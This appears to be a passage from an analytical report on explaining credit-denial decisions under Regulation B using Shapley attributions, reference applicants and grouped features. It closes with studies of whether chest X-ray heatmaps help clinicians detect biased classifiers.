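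The CFPB also supplies sample notices, one of which has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a line for "other". A lender whose model relied on a feature that isn't listed might tick the nearest entry, which would attribute that feature's influence to a listed one. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* does not allow this. In its example, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, not "insufficient credit references".

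These requirements are still in force, although the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew two circulars explaining them on May 12, 2025. The first, issued in 2022, confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The second, issued in 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, and the passages quoted above remain in the official interpretation.

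The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change its rules on denial notices. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changes the rules on policies that disproportionately harm one group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists denial notices as a topic the regulation covers. The amendments had an effective date of July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued to overturn them on October 29. The suit challenges the same three changes, so the duty to give reasons for a denial doesn't depend on its outcome.

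The 2026 rule may nevertheless make accurate reasons more important. Under the old "effects test", people could challenge a neutral-looking policy because of its results for one group. The CFPB now says the Act doesn't allow such claims. The Act still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, and proving such treatment requires evidence of what the lender or its model used.

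### From model inputs to reasons

The official interpretation gives two example methods for selecting reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people at or just above the pass mark or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for bank references and 20 for length of employment. If the averages near the pass mark are 25 and 30, the applicant's shortfalls are 15 and 10, so the first method puts bank references first. If the averages for all applicants are 28 and 45, the shortfalls are 18 and 25, so the second method puts employment first. A notice based on either comparison would follow a method that the CFPB accepts.

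Both methods assume that every factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender needs an attribution method to supply them. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

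Their method compares the declined applicant with an approved reference applicant. The score f is the log odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, so a higher score is worse. With two factors, D for the declined applicant and A for the approved one, the attribution of the first factor is

½ { [f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴰ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴰ)] + [f(x₁ᴰ, x₂ᴬ) − f(x₁ᴬ, x₂ᴬ)] }

Each square bracket is the change in the score when the first factor moves from the approved applicant's value to the declined applicant's. The second factor is held at the declined applicant's value in one bracket and at the approved applicant's in the other. With more factors, this becomes the Shapley formula with a single reference input, and the attributions add up to the gap between the two applicants' scores. The lender names the factors with the largest attributions. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for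 this purpose because a linear model fitted near the declined applicant may be wrong for an approved one.

A factor often covers several inputs. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) put an applicant's credit-card limit, balance and utilization into one block, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing one of the three alone would create a record that no applicant could have. They sorted 21 inputs from a set of real home-equity applications into six blocks, including delinquency, inquiries and the age of the credit file.

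Grouping features before calculating attributions can give a different result from adding up their attributions afterwards. Suppose the score rises by 6 only when an applicant has a high balance, a low limit and a recent missed payment, and that recent inquiries add 2.5 independently. If all four are treated as separate features, the first three get 2 each. Adding balance and limit then gives revolving credit 4, compared with 2.5 for inquiries and 2 for missed payments. If balance and limit are instead treated as one block, only two features share the 6 points, so revolving credit and missed payments get 3 each. A notice with two reasons would then name missed payments instead of inquiries. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that lenders therefore can't, in general, calculate a block's attribution by adding up ordinary SHAP values for its fields.

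A block can also be too broad to explain a refusal. If revolving credit has the largest attribution, the cause might be a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. If a lender considers bank references and other credit references as distinct factors, the CFPB expects it to treat them separately in the notice, so a heading that merges such factors may not be specific enough. To narrow the reason down without creating impossible records, the lender could change the balance while keeping the limit fixed, recalculate utilization, and query the model again.

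### When two factors matter only together

Even with well-chosen groups, the Shapley formula may not select the reasons an applicant most needs to know. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant's credit history is short and her utilization is high. Neither fact changes the log odds by itself, but the combination adds 4. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

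| Factor | Shapley attribution | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The formula splits the 4 joint points equally between the first two factors. A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either omitted factor would lower the score more than correcting either named one. If the utilization figure in the credit file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

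This could decide whether the applicant is approved. The applicant's score is 9.5 above the reference. If the lender approves anyone up to 6 above it, correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score to 5.5 above, and the applicant would be approved. Correcting delinquency alone would lower it only to 6.5 above, which is still over the limit.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in every case. Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would credit neither. If the penalty were 4 points and two unrelated factors added 1.5 and 1, a notice with two reasons would list the unrelated factors and omit the penalty. The Shapley formula would assign 2 points to each factor behind the penalty, so the notice would list both.

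The individual ranking has a drawback in the original example too. It would select short history and high utilization, but correcting both removes only the 4 points they share. Correcting the two factors in the Shapley notice removes 5.5 points. Correcting delinquency and one of the two interacting factors removes 7, the most of any pair, but neither ranking selects that pair because both score factors one at a time.

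Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking should have to justify it, especially since one purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications. As a simple safeguard, lenders could test each factor alone and in pairs, and say in the notice when two factors mattered only in combination.

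### Which approved applicant to compare with

Every attribution in Nair and colleagues' method also depends on the reference applicant, for which they discuss several choices. Lenders commonly use very favourable values for every input, but a median or another percentile may be more reasonable. Another choice is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which shows the smallest change needed. The lender can also limit this search to inputs that the applicant can change. With either version, the position of the approval line is an estimate, and a reference that differs for each applicant is harder to explain to customers.

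Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The first of the CFPB's two example methods makes this comparison. The comparison also suits the notice's educational purpose, since applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues' illustration instead used a profile well inside the approved range, with each input at a favourable 75th percentile.

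The argument is convincing, but many different people are near the approval line. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice among them matters, using simulated credit records with 400 declined applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with 50 people whose predicted risk was just low enough for approval, chosen either at random or because the model's decision trees treated them most like the applicant. Switching between these two comparison groups changed the top reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%.

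They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The attributions, in log odds, were:

| Block | Random group near the line | Similar group near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
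| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of its credit on average, so utilization could not explain the gap. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, which reduced the attribution to delinquency, but they used only 27% of their credit. Both columns describe the same model and applicant. Whatever an applicant has in common with the reference drops out of the attributions, just as h's influence went into the baseline in the earlier calculations when its value never changed.

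The 0.40 for the age of the credit file could lead to a notice that is accurate but misleading. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, while those in the random group averaged under seven. In the simulated risk formula, a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their available credit, so the long history counted against this applicant. A notice based on the random group would give delinquency and length of credit history as its top two reasons. The official interpretation doesn't require the lender to say in which direction a factor counted, and almost anyone would assume the history was too short.

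Combining values from two people seems to have done little harm here, although it can create unrealistic records, which was the main objection to the independent rule for filling in features. The model's typical error on the combined records was 0.24 to 0.27, about the same as on the declined applicants themselves (0.23 to 0.30). These errors are small compared with the average gap of 1.48 but large enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked reasons. The result may not carry over to real credit data, because the risk formula was smooth and known.

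Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish these attributions from how much information a block adds about default once the rest of the record is known, which a lender might mistake for a reason. For declined applicants, revolving credit had an average attribution of 0.42 but added only 0.19 of information about default, partly because missed payments and inquiries already indicate the same financial stress. The notice has to explain the score, so the attribution is the relevant number, even if the model gives utilization more weight than a lender would expect from the information it adds.

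### Checking the reasons that lenders give

The research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested explanation tools for lenders in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending* (2023). They tested products from seven companies and open-source methods on models that predict whether credit-card customers will fall behind on payments. Some tools reliably identified features that drove the refusals of models, including complex ones, but quality varied and no tool was best for every task. This is encouraging evidence that lenders can explain complex models, but a test that changes only the named features can't show that the notice includes every principal reason, which the regulation also requires.

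Lenders also have an interest in which explanation an applicant receives. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal research warning that a company can select an explanation that is difficult to contest when several are defensible. Lenders could do this through their choice of comparison group, which determined the top reason for about a third of the simulated applicants. Fixing the grouping, the reference and the treatment of joint effects before seeing any results would remove much of this freedom. People can also deliberately produce explanations that omit a decisive feature. To rule this out, an auditor needs to query the model directly, including by changing inputs that don't appear in the notices.

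### Heatmaps and clinicians

In medicine, the explanation is often a heatmap over an image, which a clinician uses to judge whether to trust the classifier. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps help clinicians make that judgement in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

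Each clinician first judged two cases without help. They then saw six cases with a classifier's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that was systematically biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
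| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does show that clinicians can't count on heatmaps to protect them from a biased classifier.

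The biases help explain why. One model, for example, was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. A heatmap can highlight bones or soft tissue that reveal a patient's age, but it can't show that the model is using age. The clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and then guess what information the model was using from it. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that such models could be systematically biased. Similarly, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study became clearly suspicious only if they had been warned.

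Heatmaps may also highlight the wrong place. Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). One group of radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how well the heatmaps matched these outlines. A second group also outlined the signs, to show how closely radiologists agree. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group. The gap was widest for signs that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

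Part of this gap probably comes from the explanation features. Grad-CAM scores a coarse grid of cells and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so it can't trace a sign of disease much smaller than a cell. But agreement with radiologists measures plausibility, so the gap doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. If the classifier relied on a tube left in the chest by earlier treatment, a heatmap that marked the tube would be faithful but score badly. When the highlight falls outside the diseased area, a clinician can't tell whether the heatmap is wrong about the classifier or the classifier is relying on the wrong evidence.
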